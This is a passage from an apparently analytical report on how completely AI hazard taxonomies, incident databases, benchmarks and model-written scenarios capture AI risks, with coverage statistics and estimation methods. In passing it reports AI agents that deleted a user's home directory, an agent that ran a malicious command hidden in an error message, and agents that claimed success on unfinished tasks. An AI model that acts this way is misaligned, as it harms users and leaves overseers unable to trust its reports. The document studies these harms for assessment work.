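
Fixation should do less damage in hazard identification than in design, because an assessor who lists a fifth scam has only wasted some time, while a designer who copies a faulty cup has produced another faulty cup. But the assessor may then feel finished with the heading and stop looking for other hazards. Assessors could reduce this risk with almost no extra effort by writing down their own ideas under each heading before they look at any examples.

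### Comparing expert lists with the harms people report

Reports from the public can reveal gaps that an expert list's users wouldn't notice. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model go through 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model extracted short descriptions of the harms, merged similar ones, and sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers didn't give it an existing taxonomy, though it may have learned about some in training.

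Two researchers then checked how well the Reddit taxonomy covered the 24 subdomains in the MIT domain taxonomy. It fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3. The missing subjects were abstract ones that concern society as a whole, such as AI welfare and the centralisation of power. Its partial coverage included cyberattacks, for example, but not the development of weapons. People on Reddit did mention the omitted subjects, but too rarely for them to get a category.

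The Reddit taxonomy also had categories that MIT's lacked, including unfair pay set by algorithms for gig workers, companies training models on users' data without proper consent, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Workers also described the extra work created when managers adopted AI tools too early. Rowe and colleagues don't count how many categories MIT's taxonomy lacks, so their comparison can't show which taxonomy is more complete.

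About 8,500 posts were about losing a companion. The number rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it permanently retired GPT-4o after briefly bringing it back. Some people wrote about the model as they might about a friend who had died. Others said they had never wanted an AI friend but missed the model's tone and thought users should have a choice.

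These posts are useful for discovering harms but much less useful for counting them. When the researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had picked out, 15 weren't about AI harm. At that rate, more than 170,000 of the 575,000 posts aren't about AI harm. The most common category, which applied to 45% of posts, was user frustration, and many of those posts were routine complaints about a product. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than people in general.

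Incident databases have different gaps. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, drawn from two databases, by the harm, who suffered it and what went wrong. It identified 41 kinds of harm, only one of which was missing from the earlier literature it reviewed. The paper calls this harm "overburdening ecosystems", meaning that AI-generated material floods a place intended for human work. For instance, several magazines closed their online submissions because they received so many poor AI-written stories.

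Only one of the 41 harms was new, which suggests that expert taxonomies cover reported harms quite well, at least under broad headings. But the result is partly circular, because the researchers began by merging two earlier taxonomies, one of which had already been tested on publicly reported incidents. The people classifying the incidents may also have fitted some unfamiliar harms into familiar categories, much as the students blamed the battery for ignition faults.

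The incidents and the Reddit posts differ greatly in who was harmed. Most incidents harmed people who hadn't used the AI system, such as the victims of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), while more than 70% of the Reddit posts were about harm to the person writing. The difference probably has more to do with the sources than with AI, since people write on Reddit about their own lives and journalists like stories about deepfakes. An assessor who relied on either source alone would misjudge who is at risk.

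### Hazards without a category

The simplest kind of gap is a hazard with no category, such as AI welfare in the PRA for AI taxonomy. That taxonomy also has no aspect specifically for harm that a safeguard causes. Slovic and colleagues describe how dams and levees make people feel safe enough to build on a flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. In the electricity example, once the supplier has capped the agent's disconnections, staff might stop their Friday checks of its decisions, and smaller errors could then go on for months.

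The loss of AI companions is a similar case. Assessors could record users' grief under the PRA for AI taxonomy's aspect for psychological harm to individuals. But they are likely to see withdrawing a model as a way to prevent harm, so they may never consider that it could cause harm.

The fault-tree experiments show why adding a blank "other" line to the end of a list isn't enough to fix these omissions. If assessors reach it when they are tired and only have to confirm that nothing is missing, they will probably leave it empty. It would be better to give "other" as much time as a named aspect and require the team to write down several hazards that don't fit anywhere else. The team would then look for missing hazards instead of guessing how many there are. This fits the earlier finding that people list more of their objectives when challenged to do better.

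A second taxonomy may help more than an open entry, because its headings can suggest things the team wouldn't think of unaided. An assessor who compared the PRA for AI list with MIT's would need only minutes to find AI welfare and competition between developers. Comparing lists helps less if their creators all read the same papers. None of the expert taxonomies that Rowe and colleagues reviewed had a direct equivalent of companion grief.

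Outside reviewers can also supply missing categories, but they should write their own list from a description of the system before they read the team's. A reviewer who reads the team's list first may overlook what it omits, like a mechanic looking at a shortened tree. PRA for AI similarly has team members estimate risks independently, then compare their reasoning if they disagree widely. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend outside experts as a source of new hazards, but don't say whether these experts should see the existing list first.

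### Categories too broad to suggest anything

Users can also miss a hazard when the list includes the right category. The most common complaints about algorithmic bias on Reddit came from gig workers, such as delivery drivers and people paid to label data, who thought the algorithms setting their pay were unpredictable and manipulative. PRA for AI has an aspect for individuals' economic opportunities, which covers this. But an assessor who reads that heading may think only of people losing their jobs to AI and overlook how algorithms set gig workers' pay.

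Privacy is another broad heading, and the Reddit taxonomy divides it into four kinds of harm:

- **Exposure of personal information:** someone who had used a chatbot as a therapist deleted the account but was still terrified that the conversations would leak.
- **Leaks of business data:** a junior employee pasted more than 200 customer records into a chatbot while fixing a database query.
- **Training without consent:** people refused to let a company train on their data, but software updates reset their choice.
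- **Surveillance:** a smart home device began to comment on the emotion in its owner's voice.

These need different remedies. A company that promises to delete conversations properly does nothing to stop the employee.

Adding examples from real incidents should help here, because a specific case is easier to think about than a heading. The drawback is that people fixate on examples, and the published incidents would focus their attention on a few subjects. Of the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues studied, 108 involved impersonation or identity theft, while only 2 involved environmental harm. A taxonomy with examples in these proportions would have many of impersonation and almost none of environmental harm, where most assessors need more help. A team could instead choose two or three very different examples for each heading, regardless of how often each kind occurs, and invent some where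 no incidents exist.

The other possible remedy is to divide a broad category into narrower ones. This gives people more specific prompts, but it may also make them think the whole subject is more important, as splitting a branch of the fault tree did. That effect matters more when the team is deciding where to spend its remaining time than when it is only looking for hazards.

### Hazards between categories

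Earlier taxonomies included the loss of human creativity, a gradual effect on society that is closely related to the flood of AI-written stories. But the immediate problem for a magazine was that its editors received more than they could read. Li and colleagues found 26 incidents of this kind, more than the 19 they classified as a loss of creativity or critical thinking.

Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Engineers who examined the compartment and the controls separately could easily have thought both were safe. Searching through pairs of aspects is a more direct way to look for such interactions.

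Overlapping categories should catch hazards near a boundary when one person goes through the whole list, but they may work less well when a team divides the list. If one assessor covers society and another covers individuals, both might think of the overwhelmed editors and each leave them to the other. The team can avoid this by agreeing that everyone records any hazard near a boundary.

Clearer definitions can't remove the problem. Rowe and colleagues included boundaries in the definition of each category, but when two researchers judged whether the model had put 60 posts in the right categories, they agreed on only 72% of them.

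Assessors can also sort the finished scenarios by a different scheme. The PRA for AI workbook lets them link each scenario to six broad dangers, such as the breakdown of governance or the failure of critical infrastructure, or to categories of their own. If a team finds that none of its scenarios involve public health, it has a reason to look there again. This check takes little effort, but six headings are too coarse to reveal a problem as specific as the magazine editors'.

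### Lists that fall out of date

A good list can become inadequate within a year. Li and colleagues considered treating code as a separate kind of AI output, but only 3 of their 499 incidents involved it, so they merged it with text. The Reddit posts from early 2026 show how quickly this changed. Complaints about AI agents rose steeply as companies released products that could act on people's computers. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted an entire home directory. Another agent hit an error while installing software and, while trying to fix it, ran a malicious command hidden in the error message, which gave a hacker access to the computer.

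Rowe and colleagues argue that most taxonomies treat cases involving AI agents as extensions of older privacy and security risks. But many users were worried because they couldn't tell what an agent had done, or stop it in time. In several cases an agent reported success when it hadn't completed the task.

The top levels of PRA for AI cover these cases fairly well, since they include autonomy, tool use and access control. The examples under them will become outdated much faster, so developers of a taxonomy should revise the lower levels often and can probably revise the upper ones less often.

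Regular revision still comes after the harm. Rowe and colleagues note that expert revisions take months or years, while on Reddit they could see the effect of a product change within days. Developers could use this kind of monitoring to decide when to revise a taxonomy, but only after harm has occurred, such as an agent deleting someone's files. Wisakanto and colleagues also suggest tracking warning signs inside the system, such as a sudden jump in its ability to deceive, and repeating the assessment when one appears. This could give earlier warning, but only of dangers that someone has chosen to measure.

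The people who revise a list may also share the same gaps in knowledge. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors using different methods can all be unaware of very recent findings that haven't spread widely. A revision committee should therefore include people who use the newest systems every day, as well as people who have written earlier taxonomies.

### Slow harms and harms spread over many systems

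Accidents to coal miners were obvious, but Slovic and colleagues note that people were slow to discover how acid rain from coal was harming ecosystems. No single day's smoke did enough damage to be reported as a disaster.

Incident databases have the same weakness. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden. The researchers warn that harms that build up over months or years are therefore unlikely to appear. They also chose not to guess whether an incident was part of a longer trend. Only one of the 499 incidents involved job loss and only one involved addiction, although Reddit users complained about dependence on AI often enough to give it its own subcategory. Adding more incidents to a taxonomy would do little to fill the gap, and could make it worse by leading assessors to believe that slow harms are rare.

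Reddit posts can reveal a harm only when the people affected can connect it to AI. Someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot usually knows what the problem is, but a worker whose wages have grown a little more slowly because employers across an industry use similar software may never find out. The company that made the software may not notice either, because it sees only its own customers.

Assessors can look for these harms with propagation operators such as accumulation and correlation, though a standard PRA for AI assessment leaves the operators out. Outside reviewers are the best remedy, provided they have data on whole populations. Rowe and colleagues say that labour economists or environmental scientists might have emphasised quite different harms in the same Reddit posts. Such reviewers could also look beyond the posts. An economist with wage records from hundreds of employers could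 find a wage decline that no worker had complained about and no employer would have reported as an incident.

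## Can the share of hazards found be measured?

People use "coverage" for three easily confused quantities. Suppose the electricity supplier's team has gone through all 61 aspects in PRA for AI, listed 55 hazards and tested 11 of them.

| Quantity | What it compares | The supplier's result |
|---|---|---|
| Categories visited | Headings the team considered, out of all the headings on its list | 61 of 61, or 100% |
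| Hazards found | Hazards the team wrote down, out of all that exist | 55 of an unknown number |
| Hazards tested | Hazards the team ran tests on, out of those it wrote down | 11 of 55, or 20% |

The supplier could truthfully report complete coverage without knowing whether the 55 hazards it found are nearly all of them or a small fraction, because a completed list proves only that the team considered every heading. The students who used STRIDE, for example, missed nearly two-thirds of the threats on average.

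Automated testing has the same problem. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that attacks language models to find their flaws. Its "coverage score" is the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the program finds a flaw, so one flaw in each category could be enough for the maximum score. The paper sensibly reports the rate at which the program finds distinct flaws separately.

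### Comparing frameworks with a longer list

Nobody has a complete list of AI hazards to check an assessment against, but researchers can compare a short list with a longer one. Slattery and colleagues did this for the frameworks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. They copied out the risks each framework describes, assigned each risk to one of their 24 subdomains, and counted how many subdomains each framework mentioned.

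The 65 documents mentioned an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, or 33%. The narrowest mentioned one and the broadest mentioned 19, which is 79%, although the preprint gives 70%.

| Most often mentioned | Share of documents | Least often mentioned | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | AI welfare and rights | 3% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | Risks from several AI systems interacting | 5% |
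| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | Unequal performance across groups | 17% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | Competition between developers | 21% |

Only a quarter of the documents mentioned AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which are a large part of what developers should look for under the EU's Code of Practice. A team that relied on one typical framework would have no prompt to consider two-thirds of the subdomains.

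The 33% still measures categories covered, and it depends on the list Slattery and colleagues used for comparison. They built that list from the same frameworks, so a risk the frameworks all omit can't lower any of their scores. The coding may also make some frameworks look narrower than they are. One person coded each risk and chose a single subdomain even if several fitted, so a framework that describes a few broad risks is credited with fewer subdomains than one that splits the same material into many. Some of the documents also had a narrower subject, such as language models.

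The average share of subdomains that a framework covers has hardly changed as the collection has grown. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that frameworks in the first version covered an average of 34% of the 23 subdomains at the time, and that nearly a quarter of the frameworks covered less than 20%. That version had 43 frameworks, so the 22 that the team added next were apparently no broader. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more that December, bringing the total to 74.

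### Counting what benchmarks test

A hazard can be on everyone's list without anyone testing for it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well public benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code. They sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, a slightly shorter list than the final Code's.

There were too many questions to sort by hand, so the researchers used a language model. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, and more than one expert labelled some of the questions so that the researchers could check whether they agreed. Three models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers then used it to sort the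 full set, and it could put a question in more than one category.

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
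| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Failing to coordinate, or conflicting, with other AI systems | 0 |

Even the large numbers exaggerate how much the benchmarks test. Most of the questions about making things up come from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, and count only because a wrong answer is a kind of false statement. The 813 questions on misalignment mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, and a badly misaligned model could answer them correctly. Only 642 questions directly concern harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks. Prandi and colleagues calculate that 88% of the questions bear on this risk, but they reach that figure by adding up questions on false statements, bias and other categories, and counting some questions more than once.

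The small counts are less certain than they look. A category with 17 questions out of 194,955 would probably not appear in a random sample of 597, so the comparison with experts is little evidence of how well the model recognised rare categories. Prandi and colleagues argue that gaps this large would remain even with a reasonable amount of misclassification. That seems right for the overall pattern, but not necessarily for every count of zero.

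A hazard with a zero may also have tests that the count left out. The six benchmarks are mostly general, and Prandi and colleagues excluded coding tests and the confidential evaluations that companies commission. Their survey of developers' documents lists biosecurity tests from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic used, but those tests aren't among the six. Specialised tests also exist for some of the empty categories. METR's RE-Bench gives AI agents research problems in machine learning, and RepliBench, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests skills that a model would need to copy itself. OpenAI also tests for hacking, as its rating of Astra shows. Including such tests would reduce the number of zeros, but the count would still cover only hazards that already have a category.

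### Estimating what two teams both missed

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of animals they haven't seen. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. The same method can be applied to hazards if two teams search the same system without talking to each other.

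Suppose one team finds *n*₁ hazards, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists. The estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the supplier's two teams find 40 and 30 hazards, 15 of them found by both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 15 = 80. The second team found 15 of the first team's 40 hazards, or 37.5%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 hazards are 37.5% of the total, which makes the total 80. Together the teams have found 55 different hazards, or about 69% of the estimated total, which leaves about 25 to find.

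The calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, which is clearly false. Any team would list well-known hazards such as fraud, leaked data and AI systems that make things up. Suppose 10 of the 15 shared hazards are of this kind. Finding them is no evidence of how well either team searches for obscure hazards. Without them, the teams found 30 and 20 hazards and shared only 5, which gives an estimate of 120 obscure hazards. Adding back the 10 well-known ones makes 130, so the teams have found 42% of the total instead of 69%.

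An outsider should decide which hazards are famous before seeing who found them. Otherwise the teams may call a hazard famous because both listed it, which would make the estimate too high.

The estimate can also be too high if the teams are good at different things. A team of electricians might find 40 hazards and a team of AI engineers 30, with only 3 in common, which gives an estimated total of 400. Some of that total would reflect the teams' different training rather than undiscovered hazards. If they had no hazards in common, the formula would give no answer.

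The two teams' lists provide no information about hazards that neither team can find. If nobody at the supplier knows enough to think of the electrician's accident, the overlap will be the same as if the hazard didn't exist. Two teams that use the same taxonomy are especially likely to miss the same hazards. It would be better for one to scan the taxonomy while the other draws a control diagram or talks to customers, although the overlap would then be harder to interpret.

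### How well this worked for software

Software engineers have tried capture-recapture on inspections, in which several people separately read a document to look for defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested the method on documents whose number of defects was already known. NASA software professionals had inspected specifications for a cash machine, a car park and satellite ground software. The cash machine specification, for example, had 29 known defects in 17 pages. The researchers took every possible group of two or more inspectors, estimated the total number of defects from the overlap between the defects each inspector found, and compared the estimate with the real number.

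The estimates were usually too low, and they were least accurate for small groups of inspectors. No version of the method was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. Even the best version for three inspectors had a typical error of more than 27%. With four or more, the best versions had typical errors of 5% to 16%, or one to five defects in the cash machine document.

Those versions allow some defects to be harder to find than others. The one that Briand and colleagues recommend, the jackknife, looks at how many defects only one person found. In its simplest form, the estimated total for *k* people is:

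N = D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k

Here *D* is the number of different defects the group found and *f*₁ is the number that only one member found. If four people at the supplier find 55 hazards and 28 of them are on only one person's list, the estimate is 55 + 28 × 3/4 = 76. A large number of hazards found by only one person suggests that a fifth person would find more.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because real inspections don't meet its assumptions. Grouping the faults and making a separate estimate for each group improved the results, much like separating famous hazards from obscure ones. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but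 that the field still lacked experience of using the method in practice.

Nobody seems to have used capture-recapture to estimate how many hazards of an AI system remain undiscovered. It would probably work less well than in the NASA inspections. A 17-page document has a fixed number of defects, and inspectors can mostly agree on what a defect is, but the supplier's agent can gain new hazards whenever someone changes its permissions. Researchers also can't check the estimates as Briand and colleagues did, because there is no AI system whose hazards are all known.

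But the supplier could try it with very little extra work. If four assessors each list hazards separately under every heading before discussing them, as they should anyway, the supplier already has the data. The estimated total is best treated as a minimum, so if the assessors have found 55 hazards, an estimate of 76 is a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of 57 is a much weaker reason to stop.

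A related method is to plant defects and see how many the inspectors find. Briand and colleagues trace this to Harlan Mills, who proposed it for software testing in 1972. The supplier's IT department could give a test copy of the agent five permissions that it shouldn't have, without telling the assessors. If the assessors notice only two, their search is probably missing a lot. Noticing all five would be less informative, because software engineers found that planted defects tend to be easier to spot than natural ones.

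### Deciding whether two hazards are the same

All of these calculations depend on how people match hazards. If one team writes "the agent disconnects the wrong house" and another writes "the agent confuses similar account numbers", someone has to decide whether these are one hazard or two. If the supplier's judge is strict and finds only 10 matches between the lists of 40 and 30, the estimated total is 120, but if the judge is lenient and finds 20 matches, the estimate is 60.

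*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows how much an estimated total can depend on the rule for grouping items. It estimates how many different items language models could produce for a task, grouping items by the words they share. Under a strict rule for treating items as the same kind, nearly every item counted as new and the supply appeared endless. Under a looser rule, the same data gave estimates of about 191 kinds for one task and 550 for another.

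Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) report a similar result in *Blind-Spot Mass* for wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing. They divided one dataset's 14 activities, such as walking, by sensor angle and movement intensity into 78 categories. The finer the categories, the larger the share of expected use that fell in categories with too few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of expected use was in categories with fewer than five examples. The broad categories had hidden how thinly the same data covered expected use.

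A developer can therefore make its coverage look better by using broader categories, without finding more hazards. A published coverage figure means little unless the developer also publishes its rule for matching hazards, preferably one it chose before the search.

### The chance that the next failure is new

Testers can instead estimate how likely the next session is to show a kind of failure they haven't seen. The statistician I. J. Good published the basic method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure is roughly *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of sessions watched and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If the supplier reviews 1,000 of its agent's conversations and 12 kinds of failure appear only once, the chance is about 1.2%.

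Developers rarely choose the number of sessions in advance, though. They check the results as they go and stop when they are satisfied, so they may stop after a lucky run, which makes the ordinary estimate unreliable. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) derives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

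The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. A language model described the failures, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. They then drew sessions at random, as a tester would. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average before it could certify, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. When a cheaper, less accurate checker did most of the labelling, the method needed only 896 fully reliable labels, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

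This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring undiscovered AI failures, and it gives a developer a definite rule for when to stop testing. But it measures how often new failures would appear, not how many there are or how bad they would be. A billing error that triggers a mass disconnection once in ten years adds almost nothing to the chance that the next session will reveal a new failure. The error also happens to many copies of the agent at once, so a tester who reads one conversation at a time might see nothing wrong. The test sessions must resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and a developer can't guarantee that for a general-purpose model whose customers keep finding new uses for it.

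### Whether new sources still add anything

A team can also keep reading new sources until they add no new hazards to its list, a point researchers call saturation. By one measure, the MIT taxonomy is close to saturation. The December 2025 update added about 200 risks from nine frameworks, and all of them fitted the existing subdomains, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative still lists 24 subdomains.

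That is weaker evidence than it seems, because new kinds of harm can fit under broad headings that already exist. One of the nine was the study that identified "overburdening ecosystems" as a new harm, and even this didn't lead to a new subdomain. The number of risks isn't conclusive either. The nine frameworks in the previous update contributed about 600 risks, three times as many as the latest nine, but these totals include risks that other frameworks had already described. The fall may only mean that the later documents had shorter lists.

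A more useful record would be the number of new, specific hazards that each source adds. If the last five reports on AI fraud added none, the team can reasonably stop reading such reports and should try a different kind of source, such as the Reddit posts that revealed grief over discontinued AI companions.

### Whether an old list would have caught later incidents

Assessors could backtest a taxonomy, much as investors test a trading strategy on past prices. They would take the taxonomy as it stood at an earlier date and check whether it would have caught the incidents that happened afterwards. For example, they could compare the MIT subdomains from August 2024 with incidents from 2025 and 2026. Much of the material is available, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative already lets people sort real incidents by date and risk domain.

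The test is too easy if judges only ask whether each incident fits a heading. The incident in which an agent ran a malicious command hidden in an error message fits the MIT subdomain for security vulnerabilities, but so would almost any attack on an AI system. This match doesn't show that an assessor who read the heading in 2024 would have thought of error messages.

A harder test is to compare incidents with the specific hazards a team wrote down beforehand. The supplier could do this every December with the log it made in January. If its agent caused 30 different kinds of problem during the year and 24 were in the log, the team would have anticipated 80% of them. The other six would show which headings need more attention. Someone who wasn't on the team should do the matching, since people easily persuade themselves that a vague entry predicted what happened.

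Even then, the 80% is a share of the problems that occurred, not of all hazards. A team that finds and fixes a hazard prevents the incident that would have confirmed the finding, so a successful assessment can score lower than a useless one. If the January log had listed 20 more hazards and the supplier had fixed them all, none would appear among the year's problems, so the team should record fixed hazards separately. Hazards that haven't caused harm yet are harder to judge, because some are false alarms and others may cause harm later.

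## Can language models do the scanning?

A language model can go through a long list of headings quickly and cheaply. A program could ask a model about all 1,830 pairs of aspects in the PRA for AI taxonomy in an afternoon, while a team would need weeks, and then move on to the 35,990 sets of three. Experiments suggest that models can write a useful first list this way, but that the lists repeat items, cover some subjects more than others, and miss hazards that people who know the setting notice.

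### A model that wrote 8,356 scenarios

In the largest experiment, described in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of the workplace risks of AI agents, mostly from scenarios that a model had written.

1. They wrote a framework with three layers: the agents with their goals and surroundings, the ways workers interact with them, and the wider effects on organisations and society.
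2. They took descriptions of 2,078 computer-based tasks, from 209 jobs, out of a US government database of occupations.
3. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the framework and one task at a time, and asked for up to five risks. It wrote 8,356 scenarios, or about four per task.
4. They added 222 workplace incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a study in which researchers attacked live AI agents.
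5. They matched each case to the closest category in the taxonomy of generative AI harms that Li and colleagues had built from incidents. GPT-4o mini matched the generated scenarios and people matched the real cases.
6. They looked for themes among the cases that matched nothing. A theme that fitted an existing category became a subcategory, and one that didn't became a new category.

The old taxonomy had 12 categories and 48 subcategories and the new one has 15 and 44, so La Malfa and colleagues must have merged or dropped some subcategories as well as adding others. The paper's main text doesn't give the share of cases that matched nothing in the old taxonomy, which would have been the best measure of how much it missed. They extended the taxonomy until it covered all their scenarios, so the full coverage they note was guaranteed.

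The model generated 8,356 scenarios, but one of the 15 categories, geopolitical and security risks, came entirely from real incidents. Only 30 scenarios concerned the environment and only 8 concerned manipulative agents. The method probably explains much of this, since a model that considers one office task at a time is unlikely to generate scenarios about national security.

The exercise still produced categories that other lists lack. La Malfa and colleagues compared their taxonomy with ten others, and none had a full equivalent for operational failures or for failures of strategic management. They also asked 26 workers to classify risks from AI agents. Using MIT's domain taxonomy, the workers put 52% of the risks under a single heading, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which is evidently too broad for assessing agents.

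### Whether the scenarios were any good

To check the scenarios, La Malfa and colleagues recruited 45 workers from ten of the jobs. Each worker rated ten scenarios about their own job. The 450 ratings covered about 100 different scenarios, just over 1% of the total. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rated all of them.

| Average rating (out of 5) | Workers | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
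| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The workers and the model both rated the scenarios plausible, but the workers rated them moderately new and the model rated them very familiar. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained similar patterns. If so, the scenarios could still help an assessor a great deal, because a model trained on a wide range of text could supply many unknown knowns even without inventing anything.

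The workers weren't asked to write scenarios themselves, so the ratings can't show whether theirs would have been better. The ratings also can't show what the model left out. La Malfa and colleagues also warn against reading the category sizes as estimates of how often each risk occurs. For example, about 21% of the scenarios describe workers losing skills or judgement, but this reflects what GPT-4o mini tends to write more than what happens in offices.

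### Tools that help people think of harms

Earlier researchers mostly used models to prompt people to think of harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that takes a planned use of AI and generates short situations in which the AI fails a particular group of people. Crowd workers and a model then filled in the harms, and together they produced a more varied set than either did alone. Nine professionals in responsible AI said in interviews that the tool had shown them harms they would otherwise have missed, which is encouraging but is only their impression.

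*Farsight* brought a similar idea into the software that people use to build AI applications. It shows them news about related incidents, and a model suggests uses, affected people and harms. Early sessions with ten Google employees showed a need for this, as none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts. In the main study, the 42 participants got better at listing harms without help, and they thought more about the people who would use the application and less about the model. The study measured what people learned, so it doesn't show what share of the hazards a model can find.

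*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a newer tool that searches 2,034 real incidents for ones that could happen again with a new product. The tool compares eight features, such as the technology and its users, as well as the text of the descriptions. A language model acting as judge preferred the tool's matches to those of a simpler method 86% of the time. But a language model also supplied the relevance scores used to train the tool, so the result partly measures how well models agree with each other. A check of a sample against human judgements reduces this concern a little.

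The 21 people who tried RiskLens noticed that its eight features omitted important things, including existing safeguards and which vulnerable groups a product affects. Tang and colleagues then added 13 features. Spotting missing features is a useful job for people, because each missing feature weakens every search the tool makes.

### Models compared with experts

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* by Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) comes closest to directly comparing language models with people. They simulated groups of six participants, each a copy of GPT-4.1 mini with a one-word attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". Each copy worked alone through the three rings of the Futures Wheel for a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app for arranging assisted dying. Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople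 did the same exercise individually, some with the option of asking an AI for ideas.

| Who listed the risks | Different risks per product |
|---|---|
| Six simulated participants | 27–47 |
| Experts without AI | 7–17 |
| Laypeople without AI | 14–20 |
| Experts with AI | 23–32 |
| Laypeople with AI | 13–23 |

The model listed more risks than people did without AI. Other experts judged 93% of its risks to be systemic, meaning they could affect society widely. In the sets of risks that people listed without AI, the share was between 12% and 43%, except for one set where it was 100%. However, the model's instructions defined systemic consequences, so some of its advantage may come from following instructions well.

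The ratings of quality were more mixed. The risks people wrote scored lower than the model's for novelty but higher for likelihood and severity. Different panels rated the two sets, so small differences are hard to interpret. Many of the model's risks were also too sweeping to be much use. A toy company, for example, could do very little with the risk that "societal inequalities deepen significantly".

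Seven specialists then reviewed the risks the model had listed for the three less familiar products. They set some risks aside because these were vague, wouldn't really be caused by the product, or applied to any AI system, as one specialist said of data breaches. But the specialists thought the list was broad, and some of them found risks on it that they had never considered in that way.

The specialists also added 19 risks. For instance, a child might tell the toy about abuse, and nobody would report it to the school or the police. The assisted-dying app could create a grey market in drugs. These risks are much more specific than most of those the model listed, and a designer could act on them. But the specialists had already read the model's list, so we can't tell from this experiment what they would have found without it.

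### Models that fill in an STPA

STPA, which searches a diagram of who controls what, suits a language model because much of the work is repetitive. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on real analyses by engineers and researchers and reported high accuracy. This is a good sign for routine work, but a test against finished analyses gives a model little credit for finding a hazard that the engineers missed.

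A model may also skip things. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a program that creates a blank entry for each of the four ways each control action could be unsafe. The model has to describe an unsafe action in each entry or explain why there isn't one. An assessor could scan pairs of aspects the same way, with one entry for each pair. The program ensures that the model fills in every entry, but the answers can still be poor.

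Their experiments mainly compare models and instructions with each other, so they don't show how well the tool would perform compared with a human analyst. No one seems to have made that comparison for a model scanning the PRA for AI taxonomy either.

### Which weaknesses researchers have measured

Researchers have measured repetition fairly well. When Fröhling and colleagues repeated their simulation, it produced few new risks after about 20 runs, and the mix of subjects hardly changed from one run to the next. In the workplace study, 3 of the 44 subcategories account for 42% of the scenarios: agents misreading a situation, agents giving bad advice, and workers no longer checking what agents do. Some repetition is natural when the same hazard affects many jobs, but it means that the list of 8,356 scenarios contains far fewer distinct ideas.

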